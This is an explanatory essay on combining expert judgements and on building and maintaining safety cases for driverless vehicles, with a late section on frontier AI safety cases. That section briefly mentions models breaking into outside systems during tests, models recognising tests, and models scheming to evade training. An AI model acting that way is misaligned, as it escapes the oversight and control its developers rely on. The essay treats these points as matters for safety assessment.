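For these reasons, a named person or body should answer for the overall judgement. Dykstra notes that when a human colleague signs off on a change, others can question her and penalise her if she did it badly. When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. This matters more as agents take over parts of the checking. The person who signs can't vouch at first hand for every measurement, but she can fairly answer for whether the team asked the people who had the evidence, whether those people learned of one another's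 findings, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

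## How the judgements of several experts are combined

The person responsible for a team's verdict has to combine several judgements into one, which is called pooling. The right way to pool depends on whether the experts answered the same question. If two engineers put the chance of brake failure at 10% and 20%, a figure in between is reasonable. But if one puts the chance of brake failure at 10% and the other puts the chance of camera failure at 20%, the chance that the brakes or the camera will fail is at least 20%, so an average would be too low.

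### Votes on the same question

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes. It assumes that each judge is more likely than not to be right, that all are equally good, and that their errors are independent. Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a robot is safe. A majority is right if three, four or five of them are, and the chance of that is

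0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

Adding more judges pushes this figure towards 100%. But if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that percentage further.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence, as the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Five engineers who watched Waymo's four hours of tests with Austin's school buses would all have missed whatever the tests left out.

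Suppose the test data are sound in 80% of cases, and each engineer then has an 85% chance of being right. In the other 20%, the data are misleading and each engineer has only a 10% chance. Each engineer is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70. But a majority of five is now right only 78% of the time, and adding engineers cannot raise this above 80%, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when the data are misleading.

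### Estimates with shared errors

Experts who estimate a quantity have the same problem. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* estimates has a variance of

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

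*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. However many experts join, *m* never reaches 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case. Two equally good experts with unrelated errors would therefore do better than a hundred who had trained together and read the same reports. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Someone choosing a panel should probably put more effort into finding an expert who has worked with different data than into finding a tenth expert.

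### Which average to use

Suppose that one expert puts the chance that a rescue robot will fail on a mission at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean is about 0.005, or 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. (Strictly, geometric pooling also rescales the result so that the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, but here that makes almost no difference.)

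The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. It depends almost entirely on the more worried expert's figure. If the optimist said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, while the geometric mean would fall to about 3 in a million. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes geometric pooling as averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds, so that very low probabilities have a large effect on the result. This is an advantage if the low figure reflects real knowledge, but a single overconfident expert can make a dangerous machine look safe.

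Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the choice of pooling method should depend on what information the experts have. They defend the arithmetic mean as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, but not as the best way to use evidence. For experts who interpret the same information differently, they favour the geometric mean, partly because the group then reaches the same answer whether its members take account of a new test result before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean the order can matter, so someone could influence the group's answer by choosing when to release the test result.

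If each expert has separate evidence, both averages are wrong. Three inspectors might each give a robot even odds of being sound, then each reach 90% after a different, independent test. Each test has multiplied the odds by nine, so together they raise the odds to 729:1, or 99.9%. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. If the inspectors had all read the same test report, the right answer would still be 90%.

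For the rescue robot, multiplicative pooling requires a shared starting probability. Suppose both experts began with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. The first expert's evidence made failure ten times as likely and the second's made it a thousand times less likely, so the combined evidence makes it about a hundred times less likely.

| Rule | Chance of failure | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
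| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 200 | One expert is right, but nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | Both have the same information and interpret it differently |
| Multiplicative pooling from 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Each has separate evidence |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that geometric pooling typically does better than arithmetic pooling on real forecasts. This is some reason to prefer geometric pooling for everyday events, but little reason to prefer it for failures with a probability of one in a million, because forecasters rarely see enough of these failures to learn who was right.

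If the owner can accept one failure in 1,000 missions, the robot is acceptable by the geometric mean but not by the arithmetic mean, so the decision depends on the choice of formula. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), discuss the alternative of keeping a range instead of a single number. Here the range would run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the owner could see that the experts don't agree closely enough to settle the matter. The next step is to ask them why. They may have been answering different questions, one about the software alone and the other about the whole robot.

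### Answers about different parts

Suppose that a robot is safe if five claims about it are all true, and a different expert is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%, by the same multiplication as for the four people behind the seagrass map. If they aren't independent, the chance is still at least 75%, because each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 5 × 5% = 25%. The chance that all five are true could be as high as 95% if the claims would all be false in the same circumstances. To be at least 95% sure that the robot is safe without knowing how the claims depend on one another, the team needs the experts to be 99% sure of each claim.

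When experts answer the same question, shared causes of error make their agreement less valuable. But when every part of a system has to work, a tendency for parts to fail together raises the chance that nothing fails. It can also make a failure much worse, since a backup is useless if it fails along with the part it protects.

Teams can also go wrong by voting. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. The same problem can occur when three assessors decide whether a taxi may drive near schools. They agree that it may do so only if it reliably detects stopped school buses and waits until their signals are off.

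| | Detects stopped buses? | Waits for the signals? | May drive near schools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The team approves the taxi if it votes on the conditions and then draws the conclusion, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. In another of their examples, workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, yet every worker opposes giving up the rise. List and Pettit also prove that any procedure that resembles majority voting in certain respects, such as giving all members an equal say and settling every question in the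 same way, can produce an inconsistent set of judgements.

Voting on the conditions lets the team leave each one to the people who know most about it, but the team can then approve a taxi that two of the three assessors think unsafe. One remedy is to ask for probabilities. Suppose that each "yes" in the table means 90% and each "no" means 30%. The average for each condition is then 70%, and if the conditions are independent, the chance that the taxi meets both is 49%. If each assessor instead works out the chance of both and the team averages the results, it gets 45%. The figures differ because averaging doesn't preserve independence, as Dietrich and List note. Both are too low to justify sending the taxi to a school. The team couldn't see how much doubt there was about each condition from the yes-or-no votes.

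### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a meeting without letting the loudest or most senior person dominate it. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A facilitator sends each expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers, ideally with everyone's reasons, but without names.
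3. The experts revise their answers if they wish.
4. After two or three rounds, or once the answers have settled, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers.

The method could help with the two estimates for the rescue robot. The first expert might explain that she has seen frost cover the cameras on similar machines. The second, who hadn't thought of frost, could then raise his estimate without having to admit a mistake in front of colleagues.

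Rowe and Wright counted studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of estimates from people who had no contact with one another. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. However, their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods.

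Many of these studies are a poor guide to expert panels, because the participants were students answering questions they had no special knowledge of, such as the diameter of Jupiter. In a 1971 study of computing staff and naval personnel, estimates became more accurate over successive rounds when the questions concerned the participants' own fields, and less accurate when they didn't. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people given only averages as feedback changed their answers more than people given reasons, but those given reasons were more likely to change them for the better.

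Answers usually converge over the rounds. If the experts moved towards the average just because it was the average, the team has learned nothing and the experts' errors have become more alike, even though the agreement can look like growing certainty. The IDEA protocol, a modified form of Delphi, therefore doesn't require consensus. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, experts investigate alone, discuss their differences, and then make a second private estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the protocol with nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The process took weeks or months because there were many quantities to estimate.

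Some researchers now simulate such panels with language models to save time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' ratings of future scenarios were positively biased and correlated only moderately with people's. Ten copies of one model also share the same training, so they may count as little more than one expert.

### Cooke's method

Delphi normally gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which dates from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, ice sheets and the long eruption on Montserrat.

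The analyst first finds "seed" questions from the experts' field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. If her probabilities are sound, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in them.

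The analyst measures how far her results depart from this pattern with the statistic

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a range, *p* is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up over the four ranges. Her calibration score is the probability that an expert with sound probabilities would do at least this badly by chance.

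With 20 questions, an expert gets a calibration score of 1 if the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the ranges. Her score is about 0.10 if they fall 3, 7, 7 and 3, which puts six of the 20 outside her 90% intervals, and about 0.0001 if they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5. A second score, for information, is higher when her intervals are narrower. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. The pooled answer is the weighted arithmetic mean of the remaining experts' probability distributions. Narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration, since an expert with ten times another's information score but a calibration score 700 times lower would still get much less weight.

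### Whether the weights help

In early comparisons, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons used the same questions that had set the weights. A fair test needs different questions. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* and also asked whether the scoring gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

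Clemen removed one seed question at a time, used the rest to set the experts' weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the questions in half, and performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. He argued that Clemen's test was biased because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict its answer.

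Later tests set the weights with 80% of the questions and used the remaining 20% for the comparison. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reported that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) enlarged the collection and reported that they did better in 42 of 49. Chance can't explain the second result, but Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote both papers, and the measure of success was his own combined score.

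The gain from performance weighting came from narrower intervals. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and perfect calibration would average 0.5. Performance weighting gives more precise answers that are slightly less well calibrated, which may not be worthwhile if the main danger is overconfidence about a machine's safety.

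Equal weighting also does well if the analyst combines whole distributions. Cooke and colleagues found that the common practice of averaging experts' middle estimates had a typical error 1.65 times as large as that of performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as that of equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their answers properly. Averaging the ends of their intervals is the wrong way to combine them. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the result is 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely to contain the truth.

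The best reason to test experts is that many of them do badly. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in these studies had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The panel's real average calibration fell in the top 5% of its shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

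It is harder to tell which particular experts are good. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the calibration score assumes independent questions, although analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then count against a good expert many times. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

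Weights are most useful when some panel members may be very unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of language models. Majority voting and equal averaging were competitive with Cooke's weights when all the models were strong, but the weights had a clearer advantage when some models were unreliable.

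### Methods for a new autonomous system

A new autonomous system has few past results against which to score experts, so the best starting point is a form of Delphi that collects reasons, asks for ranges and doesn't force agreement. People who know the same part of the system should get equal weight. The team should use this method separately for each part and for how the parts work together, then combine the results as claims that must all be true. If the team averaged across the parts instead, a high rating for the camera would offset a low rating for the brakes.

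The team can still create some seed questions. Before a trial of a new taxi, each expert could predict how often it will need help from remote staff, how often it will brake hard and how many trips it will fail to finish. The results would show whose ranges are far too narrow. Questions from a single trial share the same streets and weather, so they provide less evidence about an expert than the same number of independent questions would. Experts who are good at predicting hard braking may also not be good at predicting deaths, so the scores are more useful for questioning an expert's estimate than for setting exact weights. If equal and performance weights lead to the same decision, the team doesn't need to choose between them.

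If they lead to different decisions, the operator can start with a few taxis in the conditions that the experts agree about. Each stage then provides more answers for scoring the experts before the fleet grows.

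## How the reasons are written down and kept current

An operator that adds vehicles in stages has to review its reasons for trusting them at each stage, and some of the experts who supplied those reasons may have left by then. If the experts recorded only a signature, their successors can't tell whether the verdict still holds for a new software version. Engineers therefore record the reasons in an *assurance case*, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case.

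*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a student, Tim, who has offered to drive a teenager, Jon, to a football game. Jon's father receives a short case, supported by records and testimonials, that Tim is a safe driver. He might notice that a testimonial mentions a minor accident missing from the official record, that Tim's licence is from a different state, or that the case leaves out the condition of the car. Because the reasons are written down, he can object to a particular step instead of just feeling uneasy.

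### A case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a town wants to run a small driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The top claim might be "The shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying passengers on this route, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, when there is no snow or ice." Murugesan and colleagues recommend that every claim name an object, a property and an environment. The property here, "acceptably safe", still needs a definition, so the town defines it as causing no more injuries per passenger than the bus the shuttle replaces.

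The team then divides the top claim into smaller ones that particular people can support.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects people and vehicles and stops in time | Track tests, simulations, supervised trips | The tests included the kinds of road user found on the route | Designers and test engineers |
| After a fault, it comes to a safe stop | Tests with deliberately disabled parts | Stopping is safe anywhere on the route | Component engineers |
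| Remote staff give correct help within ten seconds | Timed drills, training records | The mobile network covers the whole route | Operator |
| Service stops before snow, ice or darkness | Operating rules, logs | Forecasts give enough warning | Operator |
| The list of hazards is complete enough | Walks along the route, reports of near misses | The people consulted know the route at all hours | Passengers, residents, hospital staff |

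The case also needs a statement that the top claim is true if all five sub-claims are true. Someone has to take responsibility for this statement, as for any claim about how the parts work together. The regulator should examine it at least as closely as the test results.

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that the manufacturer of a low-speed automated vehicle submit a safety case for the vehicle, and that the operator submit a separate one for the deployment. This makes sense for the shuttle, because the manufacturer could sell the same vehicle to twenty towns but wouldn't know where ambulances turn in each.

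### Confidence by elimination

An engineer can become confident that a lamp will light when switched on by counting how often it has lit before. The engineer can also list what could stop it, such as a dead bulb, a power cut or a broken wire, and check each of these. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed this second method as a basis for confidence in assurance cases. They call each specific doubt a defeater, and confidence grows as the team removes defeaters. In the paper's notation, 2|3 means that the team has removed two out of three.

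A score of 2|3 means that the team has removed two of three doubts, not that the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true. If a lamp's bulb and wiring are sound but the power is out, the lamp certainly won't light, even though the team has removed two of its three doubts. The score can also fall when a team looks harder for doubts, since finding seven more would turn 2|3 into 2|10. The list of doubts is therefore more informative than the score.

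Elimination doesn't make counting unnecessary either. To remove the doubt about whether the shuttle detects wheelchair users, engineers have to test it with wheelchair users, and 100 successful tests still leave a 95% upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. But the team has counted successes in a situation where it had a reason to expect failure. A thousand successful trips along an empty road would give a smaller upper bound but wouldn't address that doubt. Successful elimination can also support the prior an assessor uses to interpret a driving record.

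### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0, which combines a positive argument with a search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt that argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in three stages. The team first builds an argument in which the evidence supports the lowest claims and those claims together imply the top one. It then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Finally, it records any doubts that remain and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

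A defeater can work in different ways. A video of the shuttle failing to stop for a cyclist would *rebut* the claim about detection. Finding that someone had mislabelled the test results would *undermine* the evidence. Finding that the tests were sound but took place on a track without parked cars would *undercut* the step from passing the tests to stopping in time on a real street.

Suppose an ambulance driver reads the shuttle's case, which assumes that stopping is safe anywhere on the route. She points out that a shuttle stopped at the emergency entrance would block ambulances. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim about faults is now unsupported, and so is the top claim, however good the rest of the case is. The team could refute the doubt by showing that ambulances have another way in. If it can't, it has to change the shuttle, the route or the claim.

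Even if the town moves the route away from the entrance, the shuttle might still cross a junction that ambulances use. If engineers expect it to stop there for a few minutes once every two years, the town might accept this as a residual doubt. Someone then has to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this in Assurance 2.0.

The method also assesses how much each piece of evidence contributes. One measure is the probability of a claim after the evidence minus its probability before. If the team was 94% sure before the track tests that the shuttle detects pedestrians, and 95% sure afterwards, the tests added only one percentage point. Most of the team's confidence rests on whatever justified the 94%, so the case has to include those reasons too.

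New evidence adds most when it is unlike the old. Suppose the team is 80% sure of the claim after one set of track tests. A repeat on the same track would succeed 99% of the time if the claim is true, but also 95% of the time if it is false, because the first set has already shown that a faulty shuttle can cope with that track. Success would raise the team's confidence only to

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.81.

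Supervised trips on the real route might succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Success would then raise confidence to about 0.93.

Bloomfield and Rushby, two of Murugesan's co-authors, argue that no single attribute or measurement can capture confidence. They judge a case by its positive argument, the doubts raised against it and the doubts that remain. A case with an excellent argument that nobody has challenged differs from one that has survived hard questioning but still has a known weakness. Giving both a score of 0.9 would hide the fact that the first still needs to be challenged, while the second needs a decision about its weakness.

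One proposal is that the person accountable for the verdict write a "sentencing statement". In it she records her judgement, why she finds the reasoning sound, which doubts she explored and what evidence would have shown the claim to be false. The last item is the hardest to write without having read the case.

### Finding the doubts

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and interpret unclear evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which missed the danger that destroyed one of the planes in 2006.

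Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a team should actively search for defeaters and build counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and want opponents to argue against it. The team would criticise its own case first. Colleagues who had no part in writing it would go next, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

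One success doesn't show how often such reviews work. The comparison with a court also assumes that both sides can gather evidence, but an outside reviewer with a week and only the documents the company selected can gather little. Opposing biases don't correct a mistake that both sides share. If the developer and the critic both believe that stopping is always safe, neither will think of the ambulances. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an unchallenged case, and the reply is convincing only where the challengers have time, access and some knowledge that the authors lack.

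A checklist of defeaters, or reasons a safety argument might fail, can help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defeaters in published safety arguments into seven kinds. Some of those arguments are the researchers' own, for small drones.

| Kind of defeater | Example for a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery has never had a fault, so it must be healthy |
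| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics don't check the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversary | Somebody jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The list comes from only six safety arguments in ten papers, and some of its categories overlap. Gohar and colleagues also seem to mislabel "the drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems" as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events affect future ones. A hundred good flights are some evidence of a low failure rate, and the mistake is treating them as proof of safety.

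Reviewers can use the first six kinds as prompts, asking, for example, who could interfere with the shuttle's sensors or which part has no backup. The last kind includes "unknown unknowns", and having a category for these doesn't help anyone find them. Gohar and colleagues recognise that a fixed list could limit analysts' creativity. Someone who follows the shuttle's route with a pushchair may notice something that fits none of the prompts.

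Software can do part of the reviewing. Murugesan and colleagues translate the statements in a case into logical rules, so a program can check them for inconsistencies and gaps. It might find that one claim about the shuttle assumes daylight while the evidence for another comes from night tests. But it can't detect a false statement that is consistent with the rest, so somebody still has to check the statements against actual conditions on the road.

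### Putting a number on confidence

Several methods assign a probability to each low-level claim and combine these into a probability for the top-level claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined such methods and found that some could give implausible results. The methods' proponents had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

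Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect this criticism to apply to Assurance 2.0, because a team calculates probabilities only after judging the argument sound, and does so conservatively. This protects against giving a bad argument a high probability, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute values have little significance, and they recommend using the probabilities to compare versions of an argument or decide where to work next. They hardly disagree with Graydon and Holloway about the use that worried those two most.

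Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 viewed them negatively and only one positively.

### A safety case for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The top claim was that deploying a model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They started from an existing template for an *inability argument*, which is meant to show that a model can't cause a given harm. The template's claims are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

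Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the second claim relies on monitoring after release. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Barrett and colleagues gave each step two invented probabilities, one that the evidence supports the claim and one that an assumption behind the evidence holds.

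| Step | Evidence supports the claim | Assumption holds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They also put the chance that no delay occurs between the steps at 0.8. If everything is independent, the probability that the seven-day claim is true is

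0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming they are independent. The seven doubts come to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the method gives no guarantee. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. This was a small part of a much larger case, which would need even higher probabilities.

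More thorough cases tend to get lower scores, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective. The lower scores also come partly from how assessors choose their numbers. Dividing a claim into parts shouldn't change how sure an assessor is of it, so she has to be surer of each part than of the whole. If she gives each part 95% because that sounds cautious, her total falls even though she has learned nothing new.

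The numbers were more useful for comparing doubts. On the invented figures, removing the doubt that attacks can go undetected for weeks would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Removing the doubt that managers under pressure might not follow the procedure for switching the model off would raise it only to 0.20.

Barrett and colleagues decide which doubt to investigate first by adding the probability that the doubt is correct to the gain from removing it, then dividing by the effort required. With equal weights, the first doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 ≈ 1.38 and the second (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. Adding is a poor choice here because a doubt that is 90% likely to be correct but makes no difference to the total would score 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for the same effort as the first, and come top of the list. Multiplying the probability by the gain would give this doubt a score of zero.

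Some of the probabilities had no good source. There is no data on how often executives switch off a profitable model within a day, or on how quickly a company will notice a type of attack that nobody has seen. For the doubts in the original template, Barrett and colleagues ran a form of Delphi with 50 simulated experts, played by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated experts put seven of the eight doubts at between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, at 19%. The results varied little between runs, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. But one model can consistently repeat the same mistake, and seven figures this similar do little to distinguish the doubts from one another.

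Barrett and colleagues also ran into a circular problem. The case relies on monitoring because the team can't foresee novel attacks. If the team doubts the monitoring, it should assess the resulting risk under Assurance 2.0, but that risk depends on the same unforeseen attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that less depends on foreseeing the harm.

They thought an inability argument might suit the models of early 2025, but expected stronger models to need different arguments. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and tries to show that safeguards prevent it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer tries to show that the model won't cause harm although it could. Claude models have since broken into outside computer systems during tests, so a developer can no longer plausibly claim that the strongest models can't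 help with cyberattacks. Control and trustworthiness arguments have to cover the model's behaviour as well as its abilities, and behaviour is harder to establish when models recognise tests.

### Keeping the case current

A safety case describes a system at one point in time. If the shuttle's mobile network changes, the claim about remote help may become false even though nobody has edited the document. The team should therefore have a way to detect when each important assumption fails.

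One way to keep the reasons current is to choose an *indicator*, a measurement with a threshold at which the team reviews the claim. Suppose the case includes the claim that the shuttles make at most one unplanned stop per 1,000 trips, and together they make 1,400 trips a week. At that maximum rate, they would average 1.4 unplanned stops a week. The table shows how often each of two thresholds would lead to a review.

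| Average stops per week | Chance of a review at 3 or more stops | Chance of a review at 5 or more stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (just acceptable) | 17% | 1.4% |
| 2.8 (twice as many) | 53% | 15% |
| 5.6 (four times as many) | 92% | 66% |

With the lower threshold, the team would hold a needless review about one week in six, and people might stop taking the reviews seriously. With the higher one, a doubled rate could easily go unnoticed for a month. Totals over longer periods would help the team detect slow changes. The team should review any serious event, such as a collision with a pedestrian, at once rather than wait for a pattern.

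Other triggers don't depend on counting, such as new software, a different route, a change in how the operator trains remote staff, or an incident involving a similar vehicle elsewhere. Each could make part of the evidence out of date. If someone has recorded which claims depend on that evidence, the team can reopen only those claims.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt. The record should cover 16 things, derived from 46 papers, including who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerned, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what should make the team reconsider. The card for the ambulance driver's doubt would show that the town moved the route and still accepted brief stops at the junction. If the hospital later moved its emergency entrance, a new manager could see why that mattered.

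The cards also preserve arguments that the team rejected, so a later reviewer can check whether the reasons for rejecting them still hold. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies and leave user tests to later work. Filling in sixteen entries for each of several hundred doubts could take time that the team might otherwise spend looking for new ones, so short cards for minor doubts seem sensible.

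Keeping a case current also means being ready to withdraw permission. Operators may be reluctant to stop voluntarily, as Waymo was in Austin. Barrett and colleagues address the concern that managers won't switch off a model by suggesting that an independent authority oversee the decision. The shuttle's case could name someone outside the operator who can stop the service, the events that require a stop, and the evidence needed to restart. These terms will be easier to agree on before an incident than during one.

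### What the official rules require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft, under which most of the work falls to the manufacturer. It has to

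- run an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
- state the roads, weather and other conditions that the vehicle is for
- support its safety case with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads
- monitor the vehicles in use, and investigate and report safety-relevant events
- fit equipment that records safety data.

The authorities assess this evidence and may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft sets no numerical performance requirement. Two authorities could therefore reach different verdicts on the same safety case.

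This matters because approvals cross borders. The UN adopted the rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries can sell one another approved vehicles without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities would extend to authorities in countries receiving a vehicle approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that only the authority granting the approval would have them. A passenger may therefore depend on a foreign regulator's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document for the UN body's November 2026 session meant to make authorities apply the rules more consistently, including those on how to structure a safety case.

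The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the official notice, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other agreement, which lets each country decide how much of the rules to put into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy them into its regulations.

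The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets similar requirements. Manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must have a safety management system and report data from vehicles in use to the authority that approved them.

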